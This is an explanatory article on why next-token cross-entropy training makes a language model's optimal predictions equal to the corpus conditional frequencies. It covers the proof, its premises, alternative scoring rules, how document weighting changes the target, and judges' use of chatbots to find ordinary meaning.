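# Maximum-likelihood training and the corpus conditional distribution as a language model's target

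## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word of existing text, over trillions of words. The training program compares each prediction with the word the author actually wrote and adjusts the model slightly. At the mathematical optimum, the model would give each continuation a probability equal to how often it followed the same preceding text in the corpus, the body of text the model learned from. People may therefore read a model's output as a kind of poll of its corpus. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the poll counts and how close real models come to the optimum.

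### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, which has 12 words but 27 tokens.

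The context is the sequence of tokens before the one being predicted. It can be three words long or, in current models, hundreds of thousands of tokens long. For any context, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. In the textbook's simplified example, with a vocabulary of four words, the context "So long and thanks for" gives 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

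To produce text, a procedure picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It may always take the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a cue that an answer should follow, "Charles" is a probable next token, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". A reader of a single reply therefore sees only the token picked at each position, not the probabilities. If the pick was "all", the reader can't tell that "the" had a probability of 0.33.

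### Pretraining

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which developers set the parameters by next-token prediction on a huge corpus. Jurafsky and Martin liken it to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss.

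The principle at work is older than language models. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible. Here the data are the corpus, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (the upright bar reads "given"):

P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

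Multiply enough factors below 1 and the result becomes too small for a computer to store, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They then flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens, T:

cross-entropy loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens before t)

The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Because a logarithm rises with its input, lowering the loss is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives to the corpus, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states in a lemma. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and moves the parameter slightly in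 that direction.

At each position, training compares the model's prediction with a single token, the one that came next in the text. Jurafsky and Martin write this target as a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The training program is never given a table of corpus frequencies and never computes one. When the same context appears again with a different continuation, the second correction partly counteracts the first. If corpus frequencies appear in a model's output, they result from the balance of many such corrections.

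A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, which often isn't what a user wants. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable prediction of what comes next in a document full of such requests.

Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses; preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better; and reinforcement learning, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss on different text, but the other two change the objective. An argument from the loss on the pretraining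 corpus therefore applies directly to base models but needs extra support to apply to assistants.

### One context, three continuations

Suppose a context occurs ten times in a corpus. Token A follows it seven times, token B twice and token C once. Dividing each count by ten gives the corpus conditional distribution for that context, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is the fraction of the context's occurrences that each possible next token follows.

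p(x | context) = count(context followed by x) / count(context)

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) uses the term "empirical next-token distribution" for how often each token follows a given context in the corpus, as a share of that context's occurrences. N-gram models, the simplest language models, consist of little more than these shares, with the context cut to the last word or last few words. In a small corpus of spoken questions about restaurants in Berkeley, which Jurafsky and Martin use as an exercise, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" comes next 608 times, a share of 0.66. A neural network doesn't store a table of these shares, and its contexts are so long that most of them never recur.

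Three quantities describe how such a distribution relates to a model's prediction. Entropy concerns the corpus distribution alone and measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy in the example is 0.80. It would be 0 if A had followed all ten times, and 1.10, the maximum for three options, if the three continuations had been equally common. Entropy is also the lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach on the distribution, so even the best possible model has a loss of 0.80 on this context. This loss comes from the variety in the text, and more training on the same ten occurrences can't remove it without some further clue in the context.

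Whatever a model loses beyond the entropy is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra cross-entropy loss paid for predicting with a distribution q when the tokens arrive at rates p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero only when p and q are equal. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses this fact to identify the optimum of training. In that paper, however, p is the true distribution behind the corpus, and the corpus counts are only a sample from it. A model that assigns a probability of one third to each of A, B and C has a loss of 1.10 and so a KL divergence of 0.30. It gives the ten observed tokens a joint probability of about 0.000017, while (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives them 0.00033, about nineteen times as much.

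Total variation distance is easier to picture. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. For the uniform guess it is ½ × (0.367 + 0.133 + 0.233), or about 0.37. Izzo uses this distance to compare trained models with counts from their corpus.

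| Prediction for A, B, C | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| one third each | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.30 |

Whether a model is close to its training data depends on the measure, as the last row shows. A model that predicts A with certainty is closer to the corpus than the uniform guess by total variation distance, but infinitely far from the corpus by KL divergence, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occurred. Pretraining uses the cross-entropy loss, so it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the distance in the last column would suggest.

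### Does the model return the tally?

Suppose a question appears ten times in the training text, answered A seven times, B twice and C once. If we expect the model to give these answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, we are reading its output as a frequency-weighted poll, in which each occurrence in the training text counts once. People who write more therefore count more, whereas an ordinary survey counts each participant once. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes one such survey, in which 19 of 22 participants agreed that experience is imperative to run a country.

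Some researchers already rely on a similar reading. The same study describes a growing body of social science in which answers sampled from language models approximate the distribution of human opinion in surveys surprisingly well. Several authors explain the match by calling the models a distilled form of crowdsourcing.

Courts' use of chatbots goes further, since a judge may act on the answers. Many American judges are textualists, who interpret a law by what its words would convey to an ordinary reader. In 2024 one of them, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom, consulted chatbots about an insurance contract and later about the federal sentencing guidelines. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) discusses both cases and mentions judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have also used chatbots to interpret law. According to The Decoder's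 *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" means for the sentencing case, and the replies consistently described tangible force, through direct contact or a device.

The insurance opinion claims that language models can probabilistically map how ordinary people use words. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, objects that the basis for this claim is unclear. The obvious candidate is the optimum of maximum-likelihood training, which would be a reasonable basis if a chatbot's replies tracked the frequencies in its corpus and the corpus represented ordinary usage.

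Repeating the question matters for the same reason. If the model samples from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a single query returns C one time in ten, and a judge who asked only once could mistake the rarest usage for the most common one. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, argue that a distribution of replies is better evidence than the single reply the model ranks highest. They ran each prompt 100 times, asking whether the word "vehicle" covers a bus, a bicycle, a skateboard and so on, and compared the results with a survey of more than 2,800 people. A hundred runs estimate the model's distribution fairly well, but they cannot show whether that distribution matches the corpus.

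The critics object to different steps in this argument. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) grant that models trained on masses of human text might be expected to reflect everyday usage. They cite earlier critiques about unrepresentative training data, but their own objection is that private interests shape the models. The concern about unrepresentative data would apply even if a model reproduced its corpus perfectly. Waldon and colleagues, by contrast, list among the "myths" about chatbots the idea that they can produce accurate abstractions of their training data. They also show that slight changes in a prompt's wording can produce opposite judgments of meaning, which is a problem for anyone hoping to get a single tally of usage from a model.

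The example with three answers shows how these complaints differ. Suppose C, the answer that appears one time in ten, is true. A model that gives C a probability of 0.1 has matched its training target exactly, and fitting the same text better will not make it more truthful. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third has failed to fit its corpus but is more likely to give the true answer. Someone who wants to know what is true would prefer the second model, but someone who wants to know what people have written needs the first, along with some assurance that it is the one answering.

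## Why matching corpus frequencies minimizes the loss

The formula for the cross-entropy loss contains positions and probabilities but no explicit frequencies. Frequencies still affect the loss because the model makes the same prediction at every position with the same context.

### From positions to contexts

A language model's output depends only on its context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which different texts may continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Wherever those words are the whole context, the model outputs the same distribution, and the loss compares it with each of the different words that follow.

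Let T be the number of positions in the corpus, N(c) the number of positions with context c, and N(c, x) the number of those where token x comes next. Write q(x | c) for the model's probability. Each of the N(c, x) positions adds the same amount, −ln q(x | c), so the average over positions turns into a sum over contexts and tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ N(c, x) ln q(x | c)

The corpus conditional distribution is p(x | c) = N(c, x) / N(c). Let w(c) = N(c) / T be the share of positions that have context c. Then N(c, x) / T equals w(c) × p(x | c), and the loss becomes

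loss = Σ w(c) × [−Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c)]

where the outer sum runs over contexts and the inner one over tokens. The bracket is the cross-entropy loss on a single context. Adding and subtracting Σ p ln p inside it splits it into entropy and KL divergence:

loss = Σ w(c) × [entropy of p + KL(p‖q)], with p and q taken at context c

The counts determine the entropy, so *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) drops the entropy term from the loss and uses only the remainder, the excess loss.

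It remains to show that the KL divergence can't be negative. For every positive number u, ln u ≤ u − 1, and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. Put u = q(x)/p(x) for each token that occurred after the context, and sum over those tokens:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1] = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for the tokens that occurred add up to at most 1. The KL divergence is zero only if q(x) equals p(x) for every token that occurred. Those probabilities then add up to 1, so q assigns probability 0 to every other token.

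Each context contributes a KL term with a positive weight w(c). If the model can set its prediction for each context separately, the total is lowest when every term is zero, which happens when each prediction equals the corpus conditional distribution. The weights don't change where this minimum is, so the optimal prediction is the same whether a context occurs once or a million times with the same conditional distribution. Developers can, however, change the counts by repeating or dropping documents.

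### The ten occurrences again

In the previous section's example, A follows a context seven times, B twice and C once. Predicting these frequencies gives an average loss of 0.802 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a uniform guess gives 1.099. Putting nearly all the probability on A (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 0.7 × 0.020 + 0.3 × 4.605 = 1.396.

The near-certain model's top prediction is correct seven times in ten, but its loss is higher than that of a guess that ignores the counts. Almost all of the model's loss, 1.382 out of 1.396, comes from the three occurrences where A did not follow.

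We can also find the optimum by checking whether moving a little probability between tokens would lower the loss. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the result this way in *LLM Biases*, a study of recommender systems built like language models, using a Lagrange multiplier (a standard device for minimizing under a constraint). The constraint is that probabilities sum to 1, so any probability one token gains must come from others. Adding a little probability to token x lowers the loss at the rate p(x)/q(x). For the uniform guess, these rates are 2.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, so moving probability to A lowers the loss. For the near-certain prediction, they are 0.71, 20 and 10, so moving probability away from A lowers it. All three rates equal 1 only when the prediction matches the corpus frequencies, and then no transfer lowers the loss.

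The weights do affect how much an error adds to the loss. If the ten occurrences lie in a corpus of 1,000 positions, near-certainty adds 0.01 × 0.594, or about 0.006, to the total loss. The same mistake in a context that covers half the corpus would add 0.297. Developers usually stop training when the average loss stops improving much, and Han and colleagues point out that rare items may still be poorly fitted then, since their errors barely affect the average.

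### Where the corrections cancel

We can see why the small steps of training stop at the corpus frequencies by looking at the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each adjustable number.

The last layer of a language model outputs one number per token, its logit, written z(x). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

q(x) = exp z(x) / Σ exp z(y)

When token y comes next, the loss at that position is −z(y) + ln Σ exp z. Its slope with respect to the logit of x is q(x) − 1 if x is the token that came next, and q(x) if it is not. In nanoGPT, a compact open-source training program, a single line of code computes this loss from the logits and the observed token, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows. Token x comes next in a fraction p(x | c) of the positions with context c, so over the whole corpus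 the slope is

slope for x in context c = w(c) × [q(x | c) − p(x | c)]

The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the corpus frequency, scaled by how common the context is. Training moves each logit against its slope. For the uniform guess, the differences are −0.37, 0.13 and 0.23, so the logit of A rises and the other two fall. The slopes are all zero only when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. The loss on one context is also a convex function of its logits, so it has no worse local minimum where training could get stuck.

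Even at the optimum, the corrections at single positions don't stop. With the model at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the slopes are:

| Token that came next | Occurrences | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sum over all ten | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seven weaker pushes towards A exactly balance the three stronger pushes away from it. Saunshi and colleagues derive a difference of the same form one layer earlier in the network.

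If the corrections balance at the corpus frequencies, supplying those frequencies directly should get the model there sooner. Sathe and Sarawagi (2024) tried this in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*. They counted what followed each context of up to a few tokens in the corpus and added a KL term that pulled the model towards those counts. They kept the standard loss for longer contexts, which repeat too rarely for counts to help. Models trained with the counts reached the same loss on held-out text in nearly 50 percent fewer steps.

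### Other losses have other optima

The proof relies on the logarithm. Weather forecasters and statisticians had long asked which ways of scoring a forecast encourage honest probabilities, and their terms also suit language models. A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted distribution and the outcome that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution p cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In training, the corpus frequencies take the place of the forecaster's belief, so matching them is the only optimum under a strictly proper rule.

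The cross-entropy loss is the logarithmic score with its sign flipped, and the proof above shows that it is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as a 1 for the token that came next and a 0 for each of the others. Its average over a context is

Brier loss = [1 − Σ p(x)²] + Σ [q(x) − p(x)]²

The bracketed term on the left depends only on the corpus, as the entropy did, and the squared distance on the right is zero only when q = p.

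Two other scores look just as reasonable. Accuracy gives a point when the model's most probable token is the actual next token. The second score is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, without the logarithm. In the table, lower is better for the two losses and higher is better for the last two columns.

| Prediction for A, B, C | Logarithmic loss | Brier loss | Accuracy | Probability of the token that came next |
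|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.460 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| one third each | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.396 | 0.583 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The logarithmic and Brier losses rank the uniform guess and near-certainty differently, but both are lowest for the corpus frequencies. Accuracy gives the frequencies and complete certainty in A the same score, so Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. The plain probability, which they call the linear score, isn't proper, because it is highest on average when all the probability is on the most common continuation. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that with two outcomes, the best report under this score is always 0 or 1. For example, a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent would score best by announcing 100 percent.

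When a model answers by sampling, its expected accuracy is the linear score. A model that samples from the corpus frequencies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) matches the next token 54 percent of the time, while one that always answers A matches it 70 percent of the time. Training a model on how often its sampled answers are right therefore moves it away from the corpus frequencies.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show the role of the logarithm by rewriting the cross-entropy loss as a reward. The model samples a token and receives a reward only if the token matches the text. The reward is 1/q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. A match on C at probability 0.1 receives 10, while a match on A at 0.7 receives only 1.4. This factor preserves probability for the rarer continuations, and removing it would leave the linear score. Wu and colleagues pretrained models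 of 1 billion to 20 billion parameters with altered versions of the reward. One setting produced more peaked distributions and another flatter ones, while perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) ended at similarly low values. Frequency matching thus depends on the loss developers usually choose, and they could choose a different one.

Some researchers already train with scores other than the logarithm, mostly after pretraining. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked solutions with the linear score and with the usual logarithmic loss. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 36.5 percent with the linear score and 22.7 percent with the logarithm. The two were about level on medical questions, and the logarithm did better on puzzles absent from pretraining. The results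 differ because the two scores treat tokens to which the model assigns low probability differently. If the next token in the text had a probability of 0.01, the slope on its logit is a hundred times smaller under the linear score, so the token has little effect on training. That helps when the model's existing predictions are good and the solutions contain a lot of arbitrary wording. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the linear loss as recently popularized and uses it alongside the standard one.

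Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to ordinary pretraining text, where the target again depends on the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons first, then receives a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. When continuations vary, the best policy under this reward is to always predict the most common one. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token. The average of this reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss, so the corpus frequencies are still the best prediction.

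The Brier score has the same optimum as the logarithmic score, but nearly everyone uses the logarithmic score. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain this by locality, meaning that the logarithmic score needs only the probability of what actually occurred. It is the only strictly proper rule with this property. The Brier score needs the probabilities of all the alternatives, which is infeasible for whole texts because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Shao and colleagues therefore applied the Brier score token by token. Using it in place of the logarithmic score improved translation and summarization, including in language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions. Losses with the same optimum are evidently not interchangeable when training stops short of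 it.

The same paper covers label smoothing, a common adjustment that deliberately moves the optimum. Before computing the loss, the training program takes a small share of the target probability, say 10 percent, and spreads it evenly over all tokens. If A, B and C were the whole vocabulary, the best prediction would shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.66, 0.21, 0.12).

### What the proof assumes

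Three premises carry the result from the formula to an actual model:

1. The model can represent any function from contexts to distributions.
2. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.
3. The loss covers the training text and no other text.

Izzo makes the premise about representation an explicit condition for calling the corpus frequencies the minimizer. Han and colleagues replace the network with a table that has a free row for every context, which they describe as a best case rather than a claim about how such networks work. In a real network, each parameter affects the logits in a vast number of contexts. The slope of the loss with respect to a parameter can be zero because errors in different contexts cancel, even if the model's predictions don't match the corpus frequencies in any of them.

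The premise holds only if the model is large enough. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, prove that to fit arbitrary next-token distributions, a model needs roughly as many parameters as the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size. They also prove that a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can do so with about that many. No large language model has close to the number of parameters this would require for its own training corpus.

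Their experiment bears on whether training reaches the minimum. They took 100 to 1,000 items from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and cut each one to ten tokens, which left between 377 and 2,637 distinct contexts. They trained small transformers of eight widths for 50,000 steps each. The number of parameters needed to bring the loss within 1 percent of the entropy grew roughly in proportion to the number of contexts. So at this scale, ordinary training learns the corpus frequencies almost as soon as the model is big enough to store them. However, these corpora are tiny, and the training was far more exhaustive than developers could manage on trillions of tokens.

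The proof assumes that the loss is averaged over the corpus, which makes the corpus frequencies optimal. The same proof works for any distribution, so if the loss were averaged over an endless supply of fresh text, the optimum would be the population distribution, the true probabilities behind the corpus. Suppose the population probabilities in the example are (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), and the ten occurrences came out 7, 2 and 1 by chance. On fresh text, the corpus frequencies would then have a loss of 0.962, compared with 0.938 for the best possible prediction. Developers want low loss on fresh text, so they have reason to stop short of the minimum that the proof describes.

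Training programs usually cut the corpus into fixed-length blocks and compute the loss only for contexts that start at the beginning of a block. For the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, each block has 2,049 tokens. Izzo notes that the exact minimizer would therefore count, on average, only one in 2,049 occurrences of a given string. The models he tested were nonetheless closer to the count over all occurrences, apparently because they treat a string much the same wherever it appears in the block.

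*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* gives a similar list in its bound on error. The bound is the sum of the errors from optimization, a limited sample, the architecture and finite memory. Finite memory adds error because a model limited to recent tokens can't use earlier ones.

Even if all the premises hold, the model can't match the corpus frequencies exactly. Most tokens in the vocabulary never follow a given context, so their corpus frequency is zero, but a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The slope for such a token is w(c) × q(x | c), which is always positive, so training keeps lowering its logit, though more slowly as its probability shrinks. Thrampoulidis shows that the loss of a model with finite parameters therefore always stays above the entropy. In the linear models he analyzes, the differences between the logits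 of tokens that did occur converge to fixed values, such as ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 between A and B, while the logits of the other tokens keep falling relative to them. The effect on the loss is small. A model that keeps 1 percent of its probability for unseen tokens and divides the rest in the right proportions has a loss of 0.812 instead of 0.802.

### Truth does not enter the formula

The derivation uses only counts. If every A in the corpus were swapped with a C and vice versa, the proof would still hold, and the optimal probabilities of A and C would swap too. Suppose again that C is the true answer. A model that gave C a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each would have a loss of 2.09 on this context, nearly twice that of the uniform guess, and training would push it back towards A.

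Learning what is true can still lower the loss when it helps predict the text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates the reduction for a simplified corpus, where each statement gives the correct attribute of its subject with some probability and otherwise an attribute drawn at random. With ten possible attributes and an 80 percent chance of a correct statement, a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of statement has a loss of at least 0.87. A model that has learned the facts and can distinguish the two kinds from context can reach 0.46. To do so, it assigns probability 1 to the correct attribute in a true statement and 0.1 to each of the ten attributes in a random one.

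## Which text counts, and how much

The counts in the formula come from the text that developers train on, and each occurrence of a context in that text counts once. A document therefore counts toward the total loss in proportion to its length, but its weight in the prediction after a particular context depends on how often that context occurs in it.

### Tokens and occurrences

The loss averages over tokens, so long documents contribute far more terms than short ones. A document with 1 percent of the training tokens supplies 1 percent of the terms, though its share of the loss itself may differ somewhat because boilerplate, for example, is easier to predict than poetry. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longest document in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, is a 28-million-token encyclopedia of the social and behavioral sciences.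 It supplies as many terms as about 20,000 average Pile documents.

For a single context, such as "the bridge opened in", the encyclopedia affects the target only where it contains those words, and each occurrence counts once. If they occur once in the encyclopedia and once in a short forum post, the two documents count equally. The rest of the encyclopedia affects the targets for other contexts.

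The two measures nearly agree for very common contexts, because a document with twice as many tokens usually contains about twice as many instances of "of the". They can differ widely for rarer contexts, such as a question about a particular bridge.

To allow for what developers do to their data, let N(d, c, x) be the number of times token x follows context c in document d, and N(d, c) the number of times the context occurs there at all. Let a(d) be the weight of the document, meaning how many times training counts each of its occurrences. The proof in the previous section still works with weighted counts, and the optimal prediction becomes

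p(x | c) = Σ a(d) × N(d, c, x) / Σ a(d) × N(d, c)

where both sums run over documents. If every weight is 1, this is the plain share of occurrences. A developer who drops a document sets its weight to 0, and one who includes it ten times sets its weight to 10. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write the loss with a separate weight for every token and connect these weights to the choice of training data. A weight of 0 ignores a token, a weight between 0 and 1 reduces its influence, and a weight above 1 acts like extra copies. Most developers leave the weights in the loss at 1 and change the data instead.

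Developers usually do this for whole sources, such as Wikipedia or a collection of patents. A source's mixture weight is the share of training tokens that come from it. If a source has 10 billion tokens and a mixture weight of 6 percent in a run of 1 trillion tokens, training goes through it six times, so a(d) is 6 for each of its documents.

A source's influence on a given context is its mixture weight multiplied by how often the context occurs per token of that source. A small source can therefore dominate the contexts it specializes in. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, lists court opinions as 0.47 percent of the pretraining mix. Suppose a legal phrase is a thousand times as frequent in court opinions as in the rest of the mix. Court opinions then supply 82 percent of its occurrences, and if a judge asks a chatbot what the phrase ordinarily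 means, the answer will mostly reflect how other judges use it.

### A hundred posts and one article

Suppose that 100 forum posts of 50 tokens each contain a certain context once, followed by claim A, and that one article of 5,000 tokens contains the same context five times, followed each time by claim B. A follows the context 100 times and B five times, so the target probability for A is 100/105, or 95.2 percent. Weighting the documents by length would instead give an even split, because the posts together have as many tokens as the article.

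Other ways of counting the same text give other targets:

| How the text counts | Weight for A | Weight for B | Target for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each occurrence once | 100 | 5 | 95.2% |
| One vote per document | 100 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Loss averaged within each document first | 2 | 0.001 | 99.95% |
| Each occurrence once, with the article repeated ten times | 100 | 50 | 66.7% |

Ordinary pretraining follows the top row. The article's claim counts five times because the article states it five times, and the article's length of 5,000 tokens gives the claim no extra weight. A developer who considers the article a better source than the posts can repeat the article in the training data, and 20 copies would give the two claims equal weight.

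The example treats the shared words as the whole context and assumes that the article uses the same words every time. If its author had introduced claim B in five different ways, only one of the five would count after the original words, and the target for A after those words would rise to 99.0 percent. This is because the target depends on counts of token sequences, and differently worded sentences are different sequences even when they mean the same thing.

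### Averaging within documents or batches

The 99.95 percent in the table comes from a small change to the loss, in which the training program averages the loss within each document and then averages over documents. Each token in a post then has a weight of 1/50 and each token in the article a weight of 1/5,000, so an occurrence in a post counts a hundred times as much as one in the article.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out in *Length Value Model* when such weights change the best prediction. They trained a model with squared error to predict how much longer a chatbot's reply would run. The best prediction is then an average over the replies that share the same beginning. A weight that depends only on that beginning cancels out of the average. Dividing each reply's loss by the reply's full length adds a weight that does not cancel, because the length depends on what comes later.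 Long replies then count for less, which moves the best prediction toward shorter ones. To avoid this, they averaged the loss over tokens.

The same algebra applies to next-token prediction. In the example, the documents that continue with B are a hundred times as long as those that continue with A, so dividing by length favors A. If the posts and the article had the same length, averaging within documents would leave the target at 95.2 percent.

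Pretraining programs mostly avoid the problem by averaging over tokens in batches of equal size. For K2-V2, each batch contained 1,200 sequences of 8,192 tokens. When batches differ in size, averaging over tokens gives them unequal weight. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models trained on speech, notes that the standard loss divides by the number of tokens in the batch. A token in a batch of 1,000 tokens has four times the coefficient of a token in a batch of 4,000. If the program groups sequences by length, tokens in some sequences get more weight than tokens in others. Dividing by a fixed number instead makes the coefficients equal.

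After pretraining, developers have to choose more deliberately how much each token counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, compares ways of combining token losses when a model learns from rewards for its own replies. In its example, a 5-token reply has an average loss of 2.8 per token, and a 10-token reply has an average of 1.9. Averaging these two figures gives 2.35 and makes each token in the short reply count twice as much as one in the long reply. Averaging over all 15 tokens gives 2.2 and counts every token equally. Both methods are in use, so equal weight per token is a safer assumption for base models than for assistants.

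Some researchers give tokens unequal weights on purpose. Helm and colleagues extended the context of Llama 3 8B from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and gave more weight to tokens whose predicted probability changed most when the model could use more of the preceding text. The best version averaged 68.5 on long-text tests, compared with 67.1 with equal weights. Because these weights depend on the next token, two continuations of the same context can have different weights. The optimal prediction for a continuation is then no longer its share of occurrences after that context, although the loss is still the cross-entropy.

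### A few long documents hold most of the text

Documents vary so much in length that counting documents and counting tokens can give opposite pictures of a corpus. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured this for 7.9 million PDF files from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use as their main source of text. Among the files that contain any text, 3.02 percent hold half of all the tokens and 15.54 percent hold 80 percent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all documents are equally long and approaches 1 when a single document holds all the tokens, is 0.807, compared with typically 0.3 to 0.4 for incomes within a country.

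These token counts come from splitting text roughly into words, not from a language model's tokenizer. Extraction software might also miss more text in short files, many of which are scans or forms. Foppiano therefore repeated the analysis with page counts from a separate program and found nearly the same concentration.

*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 122 million documents from the websites of German universities and other academic institutions. A quarter of its 314 billion tokens are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, while the median web page has 337. German has the most documents, but English has slightly more tokens because its documents are longer.

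| Group of documents | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl PDFs of more than 50 pages | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| Common Crawl PDFs of up to three pages | 46.2% | 6.5% |
| Common Crawl PDFs made with PowerPoint | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| PDFs in the German academic corpus | 9% | 27% |
| German-language documents in the German academic corpus | 45% | 33% |

For contexts that occur in all kinds of writing, the target therefore mostly reflects people who write long documents, such as reports and theses. But a specific claim that appears in thousands of one-page files and a few long reports occurs mostly in the one-page files, unless the reports repeat it constantly.

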